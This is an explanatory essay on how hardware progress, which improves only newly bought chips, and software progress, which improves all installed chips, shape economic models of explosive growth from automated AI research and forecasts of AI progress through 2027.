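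Progress in training algorithms raises the value of installed chips by making each one more useful for the next training run, but it lowers the value of existing models by helping rivals produce models that take their customers. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI own their models and rent most of their chips, so they bear the loss on the models, while part of the gain on the chips can go to cloud companies as higher rents.

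## Does the asymmetry change the conditions for explosive growth?

In GATE, AI systems speed up research only by making the world richer. If AI systems can do the research themselves, each improvement in chips or algorithms also adds to the supply of researchers working on the next one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out how strong this feedback must be for growth to become explosive. As in GATE, software efficiency in their model multiplies all compute, while hardware efficiency multiplies only new investment in compute.

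### AI systems as researchers

AI labour is the amount of work that AI systems can do, which in the model is the same as effective compute. In the notation used for GATE, the main equations are

C = Q × S

dQ/dt = I × H − δ × Q

(dS/dt)/S = θ_S × R_S^λ / S^φ

(dH/dt)/H = θ_H × R_H^λ / H^φ

Spending on chips, I, is a share of the economy's output. The values of λ and φ can differ between software and hardware. The last two equations have the same form as GATE's research rule, but R now measures research effort instead of money. AI systems and people supply it together:

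R_S = C^(f_S) × L^(1 − f_S)

L is human labour and f_S is the share of tasks in software research that AI does. If that share is 20 percent, doubling AI labour raises research effort by 15 percent. Hardware research has its own share, f_H, and so does research in the rest of the economy, f_A, which raises general productivity, A. AI also does a share f_Y of the tasks in producing ordinary goods and services:

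Y = A × K^α × (C^(f_Y) × L^(1 − f_Y))^(1 − α)

The return to research, r = λ/φ, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises permanently by 1 percent.

### The threshold

Suppose AI labour rises by 1 percent for some outside reason. In the long run this has four effects:

- Output rises by f_Y percent once ordinary capital has caught up, and people buy f_Y percent more chips.
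- Software efficiency rises by r_S × f_S percent.
- Hardware efficiency rises by r_H × f_H percent, so the same spending buys that much more capacity.
- General productivity rises by r_A × f_A percent. Because people also build up more ordinary capital as they get richer, output and spending on chips rise by r_A × f_A/(1 − α) percent.

Each effect adds to AI labour. If together they add less than 1 percent, every further round is smaller than the one before and the process dies out. If they add more, every round is larger, and growth is explosive when

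f_Y + r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + r_A × f_A/(1 − α) > 1

The software and hardware terms form a technological feedback loop, in which AI labour improves the technology that produces it. The term f_Y is part of an economic loop, in which AI labour raises output and the extra output funds more chips. General research links the two loops because its discoveries make the economy richer, which increases AI labour.

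Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. They find that automating 20 percent of hardware research would cross the threshold by itself, while automating all software research would only just reach it. If AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, 13 percent would be enough. The table shows how much each term contributes when α is 0.3. Because the returns are rounded, a sum very close to 1 means the case is at or near the threshold.

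| What AI does | Production | Software | Hardware | General research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13% of tasks in every sector | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| All software research, 5% of tasks elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.32 |

Hardware, where progress is embodied, has the largest coefficient. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the paper, says that automating a task in hardware research brings an explosion about ten times closer than automating one in final production, but the formula with these returns gives five times.

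The column also reports that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Growth responds so strongly because each round of feedback adds to the next. If F is the sum in the threshold formula and AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, long-run growth is (1 − f)/(1 − F) times what it would be without AI. With the rounded returns, this multiple is 2.3 at 8 percent, 8 at 12 percent, and unlimited a little above 13 percent.

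These results assume that returns to research stay constant however far technology advances. With efficiency ceilings like GATE's, the hardware and software terms would shrink as efficiency approached its limit, so explosive growth could begin but not continue indefinitely.

### Is the return to software research really 1?

If the return to software research were 1.25, the figure used in GATE and the *Takeoff speeds report*, automating 80 percent of that research would reach the threshold without a contribution from chips or the wider economy. If the return were 0.8, even full automation would not reach it on its own.

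*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the return from growth rates. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Research staff and computing for experiments have each roughly tripled each year too, so the return is 1. The paper also lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, some covering only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and others covering the whole process. The table applies the same calculation to each.

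| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return, if research effort triples each year | Share of software research AI must do to reach the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | Impossible |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 88% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 48% |

Growth in research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work now uses much of the company's research compute, research effort is growing faster than threefold a year and the return is lower than the table implies.

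Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the software loop already is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 points. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 15 points raise research effort at least tenfold, or roughly 15 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is 9 percent per point, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms would raise research effort less than fourfold.

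This puts the software term in the threshold formula at about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but also that the response to each extra point is increasing. At 0.56, automating about 9 percent of hardware research would be enough to reach the threshold, if Davidson and colleagues are right about the return to that research. The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining therefore holds for software on a fixed stock of chips, but applies less to software and hardware together.

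### Why the threshold doesn't depend on which chips improve

Davidson and colleagues note that placing hardware quality in the equation for accumulating compute leaves their balanced-growth calculation unchanged. To see why, suppose better designs did improve chips already installed. We could then measure the stock by what people had spent on it, less failures, and call this N:

dN/dt = I − δ × N

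C = N × H × S

On a balanced growth path, N grows as fast as spending, which grows as fast as output. AI labour therefore grows at g_Y + g_H + g_S.

In the actual model, H raises only the capacity of new chips. But on a balanced growth path, the compute stock must grow as fast as purchases of capacity, I × H, which grow at g_Y + g_H. The product of the compute stock and software efficiency therefore again grows at g_Y + g_H + g_S. The same argument applies if better algorithms improve only new chips.

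The threshold is the point beyond which the equations for the growth rates have no constant solution. These equations are the same in every version of the model, so the threshold is too. Physical depreciation doesn't affect the threshold either, because it changes the size of the stock relative to purchases but not how fast both can grow. This extends Phelps's result about long-run growth to a model in which progress contributes to further progress.

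The asymmetry can still greatly change how fast the economy grows at the threshold. Suppose AI does all software research, the return is 1, and doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress (λ = 1). Owners replace the 10 percent of chips that fail each year but don't expand the stock, and software efficiency starts out growing at 70 percent a year. If new algorithms run on every chip, it keeps growing at that rate. If they run only on new chips, old chips supply less AI labour for research because they run old software, and growth settles at 22 percent a year.

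The effect is smaller for hardware because AI does only 20 percent of the research at the threshold. If designs improved all chips, hardware efficiency would grow at 27.5 percent a year, but growth would settle at 22 percent when they improve only new ones.

| Loop at the threshold | Progress reaches all chips | Progress reaches only new chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all software research | 70% a year (actual model) | 22% a year |
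| AI does 20% of hardware research | 27.5% a year | 22% a year (actual model) |

In GATE, the pace of research depends on spending, so reach affects only the level of effective compute. In the model considered here, the pace of research depends on effective compute, so a lower level also slows progress.

### Six years to infinity

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, when its variables become infinite, within six years. Davidson and colleagues leave out bottlenecks and use investment rates that they call unrealistic. In their column, they add that a singularity may take many decades if the feedback is only slightly above the threshold.

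The threshold depends on λ and φ only through their ratio, but the date of a singularity depends on each of them. If AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips and the return is above 1, the time to a singularity is

1 / ((λ − φ) × g_S)

where g_S is software's initial growth rate. With a return of 1.25 and initial growth of 70 percent a year, this is about 7 years if λ is 1. If λ is 0.14, as in GATE, it is 51 years.

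In the model, the need to buy better chips slows the approach to a singularity but doesn't prevent one, because the stock gets younger as growth speeds up. In a steadily growing stock, the average age of capacity is one year divided by the sum of the stock's annual growth rate and δ. A stock that triples every year and loses 10 percent to failures has an average age of about ten months. If the stock grew at a continuous rate of 1,000 percent a year, the average age would be about five weeks. Near a singularity, the average age would approach zero, and almost every chip would have the latest design.

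This is possible only because chips in the model start work as soon as someone pays for them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that this assumption makes singularities look too easy in models of this kind, including the one by Davidson and colleagues. Each round of a feedback loop takes some time, which Ord calls the loop's generation time. If that time has a lower limit, only a finite number of rounds fit into a finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so nothing can become infinite in that period, however strong the feedback.

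Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of doubling chip speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, speed becomes infinite after four years. But if a new chip takes at least six months to reach data centres, speeds would keep doubling every six months after the third doubling, which is very fast growth but not a singularity.

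The asymmetry matters because software improvements don't have to wait for deliveries. In the calibrated model, software research alone only reaches the threshold of 1. The other three terms raise the total above 1, and each of them adds AI labour only when somebody buys chips. If installation always took at least six months, orders already placed would determine the compute stock for the next six months. Software would grow at a finite rate on that finite stock, so the simulated singularity would disappear, although growth could still keep accelerating from one delivery to the next.

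If the return to software research is above 1, software could reach a singularity between hardware deliveries unless software improvements also have a minimum delay, such as the time needed to train a model. Ord thinks every feedback loop very likely has such a delay, and that accelerating growth without a singularity is the normal case. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of AI progress into a year.

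### Bottlenecks and the speed of automation

The 13 percent threshold depends on a production function in which no task can become a bottleneck and doubling AI labour always raises research effort by the same percentage, even when AI systems vastly outnumber people. If research needs every task, extra AI labour eventually adds little because research is limited by the tasks that only people can do.

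Jones and Tonetti include such bottlenecks in their model. They find that automation raises growth so gradually that output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060.

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. To see how fast, suppose AI does 20 percent of hardware research, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one-half, and every task initially gets the same amount of labour. A 1 percent rise in AI labour then raises research effort by 0.2 percent. With a return of 5, the loop has a strength of 1, which is exactly the threshold.

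| AI labour compared with the start | Strength of the loop if AI still does 20% of tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep the strength at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1.00 | 20% |
| × 10 | 0.12 | 44% |
| × 100 | 0.01 | 71% |
| × 1,000 | 0.001 | 89% |

If AI learns no new tasks, a tenfold rise in AI labour removes almost all the feedback. To prevent this, AI has to more than double its share of tasks during the first tenfold rise, then take over about half of the remaining human tasks during the second and about three fifths during the third. Each tenfold rise takes less time as growth accelerates, so automation has to accelerate too. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore mainly about whether AI will take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did. More capable systems might do so, but neither returns to research nor the growth of AI labour guarantees it.

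Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a related problem that would remain even if AI could do every task. Growth models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. The article argues that this is implausible because a project can be divided into only so many parts that people or AI systems can usefully work on at once. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

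#### When software research needs more chips

Experiments are another possible bottleneck, and here the difference between hardware and software can change the threshold for explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but may not allow more experiments if testing an idea still takes the same number of physical operations.

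Suppose AI labour and physical computing for experiments each count for half of software research effort, and AI does everything that people used to do. The software loop alone then has a strength of 0.5 instead of 1. New chips count for more than before, because they supply both AI researchers and experiments. In the case behind the six-year simulation, where AI also does 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, the total feedback would fall about 3 percent short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues find the evidence on how easily AI labour can replace experiments inconclusive.

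Algorithms that help mainly in large training runs can also move the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until developers have more compute. If AI labour follows the same formula, with S in place of A and Q in place of T, it would eventually stop growing on a fixed stock of chips, even with software research fully automated. Explosive growth would also require AI to do about 8 percent of the tasks in every other sector, more than the 5 percent in the simulation.

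In these cases, software needs a larger total capacity, which owners would never provide by replacing old chips with new ones of the same total capacity. Under embodied progress, that replacement is enough for the stock to catch up.

Past progress favoured large training runs, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may have been a choice. Developers expected to have more computing every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that would use it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that improve what existing chips can do.

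## What the asymmetry does to forecasts of AI progress

A forecast of effective compute needs growth rates for chip spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. By late 2026 the first two were fairly well measured, but estimates of software progress still ranged from twofold to fiftyfold a year.

### How fast each part grows

Epoch AI estimates that the computing a dollar buys grew by 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. To get this figure, it divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar rose 23 percent from 2023 to 2024. It rose 91 percent from 2024 to 2025, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

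This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits shows no gain. Any benefit from shorter numbers therefore appears as software progress, whereas in GATE it appears as hardware progress. The measure also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, but values Nvidia's chips at prices that include Nvidia's large margin. If buyers shifted from Nvidia's chips to Google's, measured hardware efficiency would rise even if no chip had improved.

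Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that software advances cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Most other estimates are lower. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, or grows fourfold a year, for both training and running language models. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of this to algorithms.

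The range is wide because few developers publish how much compute they use, so each estimate is based on a small number of models. Comparisons over short periods can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year.

Estimates of software progress also depend on the assumed growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues equate a tenfold improvement in algorithms with about 15 points, so 14 points correspond to 8.6 times as much effective compute. If training compute kept growing at its long-run rate of fivefold a year, software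 contributed a factor of only 1.7. But Epoch AI also reports that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, in which case software accounts for nearly all of the 8.6-fold gain.

Growth models from 2026 use growth rates of 37 percent a year for hardware efficiency and 110 percent for software efficiency. These look like continuous rates, as in GATE. At a continuous rate of 110 percent, software efficiency triples in a year, which is what Cunningham and colleagues assume. At 37 percent, hardware efficiency grows by a factor of 1.45 a year, which is Epoch AI's figure before it adjusts for inflation. Treating 110 percent as ordinary yearly growth would give a 9-fold software gain after three years instead of a 27-fold one. GATE's starting rates of 27.5 percent for hardware and 70 percent for software correspond to yearly factors of 1.32 and 2.0, both below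 the recent measurements.

The compute stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly of late, by 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of about sixfold in 2023. The stock can't keep growing faster than purchases for long, so 2.5 is the better guide to the next few years if the sales trend continues. Hardware efficiency improves 1.49-fold a year, which leaves 1.68-fold yearly growth in spending.

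Because the factors multiply, their shares of total growth are calculated from their logarithms. The table shows these shares under two assumptions about software.

| | Yearly factor | Share of growth if software triples | Share of growth if software grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 1.68 | 26% | 16% |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.49 | 20% | 12% |
| Software efficiency | 3 or 10 | 55% | 72% |
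| Effective compute | 7.5 or 25 | 100% | 100% |

Hardware efficiency is the smallest part in both columns, though its share can be much larger in a single year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to chip spending of $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Better chips accounted for only 15 percent of the growth in capacity sold in 2024, because spending had tripled, but for 57 percent in 2025.

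Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each operation therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Some of this gain may have come from new chips, whose larger memories and faster links let software do more with the same number of operations.

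### The age of the stock

If the stock grows by a factor of M in a year and 10 percent of the old capacity fails, the remaining old capacity makes up 0.9/M of the new total, and the rest is less than a year old.

| Growth of the stock in a year | Share of capacity under a year old |
|---|---|
| × 3.3 (average since 2022) | 73% |
| × 3 (2025) | 70% |
| × 2.5 (recent growth of sales) | 64% |
| × 1.5 | 40% |
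| × 1 | 10% |

Because this stock was young, better designs spread through it quickly in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year. If buyers had spent the same money on chips of 2024 quality, it would only have doubled, so the better chips made the world's computing capacity 50 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. If the new designs had also improved the old chips, the gain would have been the full 91 percent.

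Forecasters usually care more about dates than about levels. At the measured rates, with software tripling each year, effective compute is about 40 percent lower than it would be if better designs also improved old chips. That shortfall amounts to a delay of three months, or less than two months if software grows tenfold a year. Few forecasts of AI progress are precise enough for a delay of that size to matter, so in a boom a forecaster can safely multiply spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency and ignore the age of the chips.

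### When investment stalls

Growth in purchases may already be slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new capacity has weakened since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. A deeper slowdown could come if investors lose patience or suppliers can't keep up.

The next table shows four paths for spending over three years. Each starts from a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so buyers are adding capacity at a yearly rate about equal to the whole stock. On every path, owners lose 10 percent of their chips a year, and over the three years new designs become 3.3 times as cost-effective and software efficiency rises 27-fold.

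| Spending on chips | Compute stock after three years | Part due to better designs | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 68% a year | × 15.6 | × 2.1 | × 420 |
| Stays at today's level | × 6.0 | × 1.8 | × 160 |
| Falls to today's cost of replacing failed chips | × 1.3 | × 1.3 | × 34 |
| Stops | × 0.74 | × 1.0 | × 20 |

If spending on chips stayed level, the stock of computing power would still double in the first year, because current purchases are so large relative to the installed stock and each dollar would keep buying more. News that chip spending has stopped growing would therefore be weak evidence that computing power will stop growing.

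Hardware and software differ most clearly in the third row. Owners who replace only what fails gain 1.3-fold from designs that have improved 3.3-fold, while the algorithms deliver their full 27-fold gain on both old and new chips. If algorithms worked only on new chips, effective compute in the last row would fall by about a quarter instead of rising 20-fold.

This extreme result is doubtful mainly because it assumes that software progress would continue unchanged. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen roughly a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. Its article suggests that better training data explains much of the gain, and growth in training compute much of the rest.

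The main evidence on training compute comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an experimental study that the article discusses. It compared the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of that advantage comes from two innovations, so software efficiency can appear to improve every year merely because developers apply the same inventions in larger runs. But the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong.

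If half of software's growth rate came from larger training runs, and those runs stopped growing when chip purchases did, software efficiency would rise about 5-fold over three years instead of 27-fold. Effective compute would then grow about 4-fold in the last row of the table, despite the shrinking stock of chips. That is a fifth of what a forecaster would get by holding the rate of software progress constant.

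Gains from better data do not necessarily depend on scale in the same way. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. A developer could keep making such gains without new chips, although someone has to train the larger model first.

Recent experience gives some support to the idea that AI progress can continue despite slower growth in computing. Yearly growth in new capacity fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold, yet the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning. The comparison isn't clean, because reasoning models use more computation when they answer. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is also far from a stall, and *Trends in AI* projects that the growth in training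 compute, power and cost will continue through 2030.

### Three loops with different delays

If AI systems took over AI research, forecasts of AI progress would have to account for the feedback by which better AI speeds up further progress. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) divides this feedback into three loops. In the software loop, AI systems develop better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

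For each loop, Forethought asks how many times output doubles when cumulative research or production effort doubles. This number, r, corresponds to the returns in the explosion threshold, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Most of the software estimates are close to 1. Studies of efficiency gains give 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for general problem solvers. A 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden, which counts new abilities as well as efficiency and accounts for limits on experiments, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

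For chip technology, Forethought starts from 5, the return in the *Takeoff speeds report*. It reduces this to 3 because human thought is only about 60 percent of what goes into hardware research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models. It then lowers it to about 4, and somewhat further, because the easiest improvements come first and chip technology may be nearing its limits. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the robots pushes r above 1, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

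| Loop | Which chips benefit | Approximate delay | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All | Three months | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | New ones | Many months | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | New ones | Years | 80% | 90% |

The delays come from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The probabilities are rough and leave out anything people might do to slow AI down, such as regulation.

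When loops run together, their returns add up, as in the explosion threshold, which raises the joint chances. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one had an r above 1 would already be 82 percent. Forethought's joint figure is lower, at 75 percent, because the same facts could weaken several loops at once. For example, extra intelligence may not help research much if the main obstacles lie elsewhere.

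Embodiment changes neither these probabilities nor the explosion threshold, but it does affect the order in which the loops would start. The loop most likely to sustain acceleration takes years to act, while the one with even odds of doing so could start within months on chips already running. If AI research sped up in one year while chip output barely changed, the acceleration would not necessarily fade, because the two stronger loops might not have started yet.

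### Can software research manage without more chips?

Only the software loop could run on a fixed stock of hardware. Forethought's report on the software intelligence explosion argues that AI systems able to do all of AI research might produce dramatically better successors within months, even with no new chips. The two obstacles it identifies are that a fixed stock limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and that each new generation of models may take months to train.

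The report's answer to both is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training need. Suppose a training run takes three months and a new algorithm doubles S. The developer can use twice as much effective compute in the next three-month run, or repeat a run of the old size in six weeks. It could also split the gain, using about 1.4 times as much effective compute and finishing in nine weeks. Progress can therefore speed up on fixed hardware, but part of each gain has to go into shortening the run instead of improving the model.

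Experiments are harder to scale down. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If that is typical, researchers have to test ideas in large runs, and even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Forethought cites a review by Eth and Davidson that accounts for this bottleneck and still puts r between 0.5 and 2, so the question remains about as open as before.

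Faster estimates of software progress could raise or lower r. Earlier calculations assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, the same research effort has produced more progress, and r about doubles. But if much of the measured progress came from scaling up training, less of it came from research, and r should be lower. According to Epoch AI, existing models of a software explosion leave out this dependence on scaling. The scaling bottleneck limits how much new algorithms are worth once found, whereas an experiment bottleneck limits how fast researchers find them.

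The article's author now thinks a software explosion is less likely than before, but doesn't rule it out, and gives about a 15 percent chance of roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. GATE could not produce such a year at its default settings, because its software ceiling is only four orders of magnitude above the starting point. That ceiling is close to a guess, so it is weak evidence against the 15 percent estimate.

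My reading of these estimates would put most weight on the data question.

A fixed stock of chips constrains progress less if most of the recent gains came from better data, because AI systems could build better training tasks without larger training runs. If most of the gains came from scale, the software feedback loop would slow soon after chip deliveries slowed.

### Hardware overhang

An algorithm that doubles S doubles the effective compute of the whole hardware stock, so the same discovery adds more effective compute if it comes later, when the stock is larger. AI researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for installed computing capacity that better software could suddenly put to much greater use.

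The potential jump from doubling S has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 some 60 very large sites had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27 percent of all deployed AI compute. This implies a total of about 44 million, although some of the sites were still under construction. Doubling S would have added the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the earlier date and about 44 million at the later one.

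Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents future chips could run. They project shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, and calculate how many chips it would allow. The chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use the most capable models of 2026, or billions that use cheaper models. The gap between these estimates gives an idea of the overhang. If a better training method made a cheap model as capable as the best one, the same chips could go from running perhaps a hundred million top agents to running billions as soon as developers had trained the new model.

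This effect exists only because new algorithms can run on chips that are already installed. In practice, the jump would be smaller than if every installed chip benefited, because a company that keeps its discovery secret can use it only on the chips it owns or rents, and some software needs features that older chips lack.

Overhang complicates proposals to pause AI development. If developers stopped improving algorithms for two years while chip purchases kept growing at their recent rate, the first better algorithm after the pause would run on a stock of chips about six times as large. If the pause also covered chip purchases, the stock would instead shrink by about a fifth. Buyers would probably order fewer chips during a pause on algorithms alone, so six is likely too high, but the stock would clearly still grow.

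Rules that rely on computing power face a related problem. Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI work through hardware, for example by tracking chips or by requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If software efficiency triples each year, a model as capable as one that just reaches that threshold today will need only a ninth as much training compute in two years, and will fall below the threshold.

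### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

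Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

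*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model that combines chips and algorithms into one number, effective compute. The model sets the amount of effective compute at which AI could replace human programmers, then estimates when developers will reach it. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* has the same structure. Lifland's group first set that amount from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and later added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

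Several of the November forecasts don't need a figure for chips. One extrapolates the speed-up that engineers report from AI and gives mid-2028. Another extrapolates the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated and gives late 2027. These extrapolations depend on computing continuing to grow as it has, so they would be misleading if chip deliveries faltered. The full model, restricted to paths that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the paths must also match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

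With dates this close, the chips that matter are mostly installed or on order, so nearly all the acceleration has to come from software. At the measured rates, with software tripling yearly, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If METR's figure describes overall progress, a 1.7-fold speed-up raises that to about 31-fold. Chip deliveries can't respond within months, so they still contribute a factor of 2.5. By this rough calculation, software has to supply the remaining factor of about 12, which means advancing at about 2.3 times its normal pace.

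The same numbers can be used to estimate how much a chip shortage would delay the predicted milestone. Suppose the required effective compute is ten months away and all chip purchases stop. Software keeps improving at its faster pace while the stock of chips slowly shrinks, so reaching the required level takes about fourteen months instead of ten. If better algorithms worked only on new chips, developers would never reach it. The fourteen-month estimate assumes that research doesn't slow for lack of experiments. Forecasters who think it would slow should expect a much longer delay.
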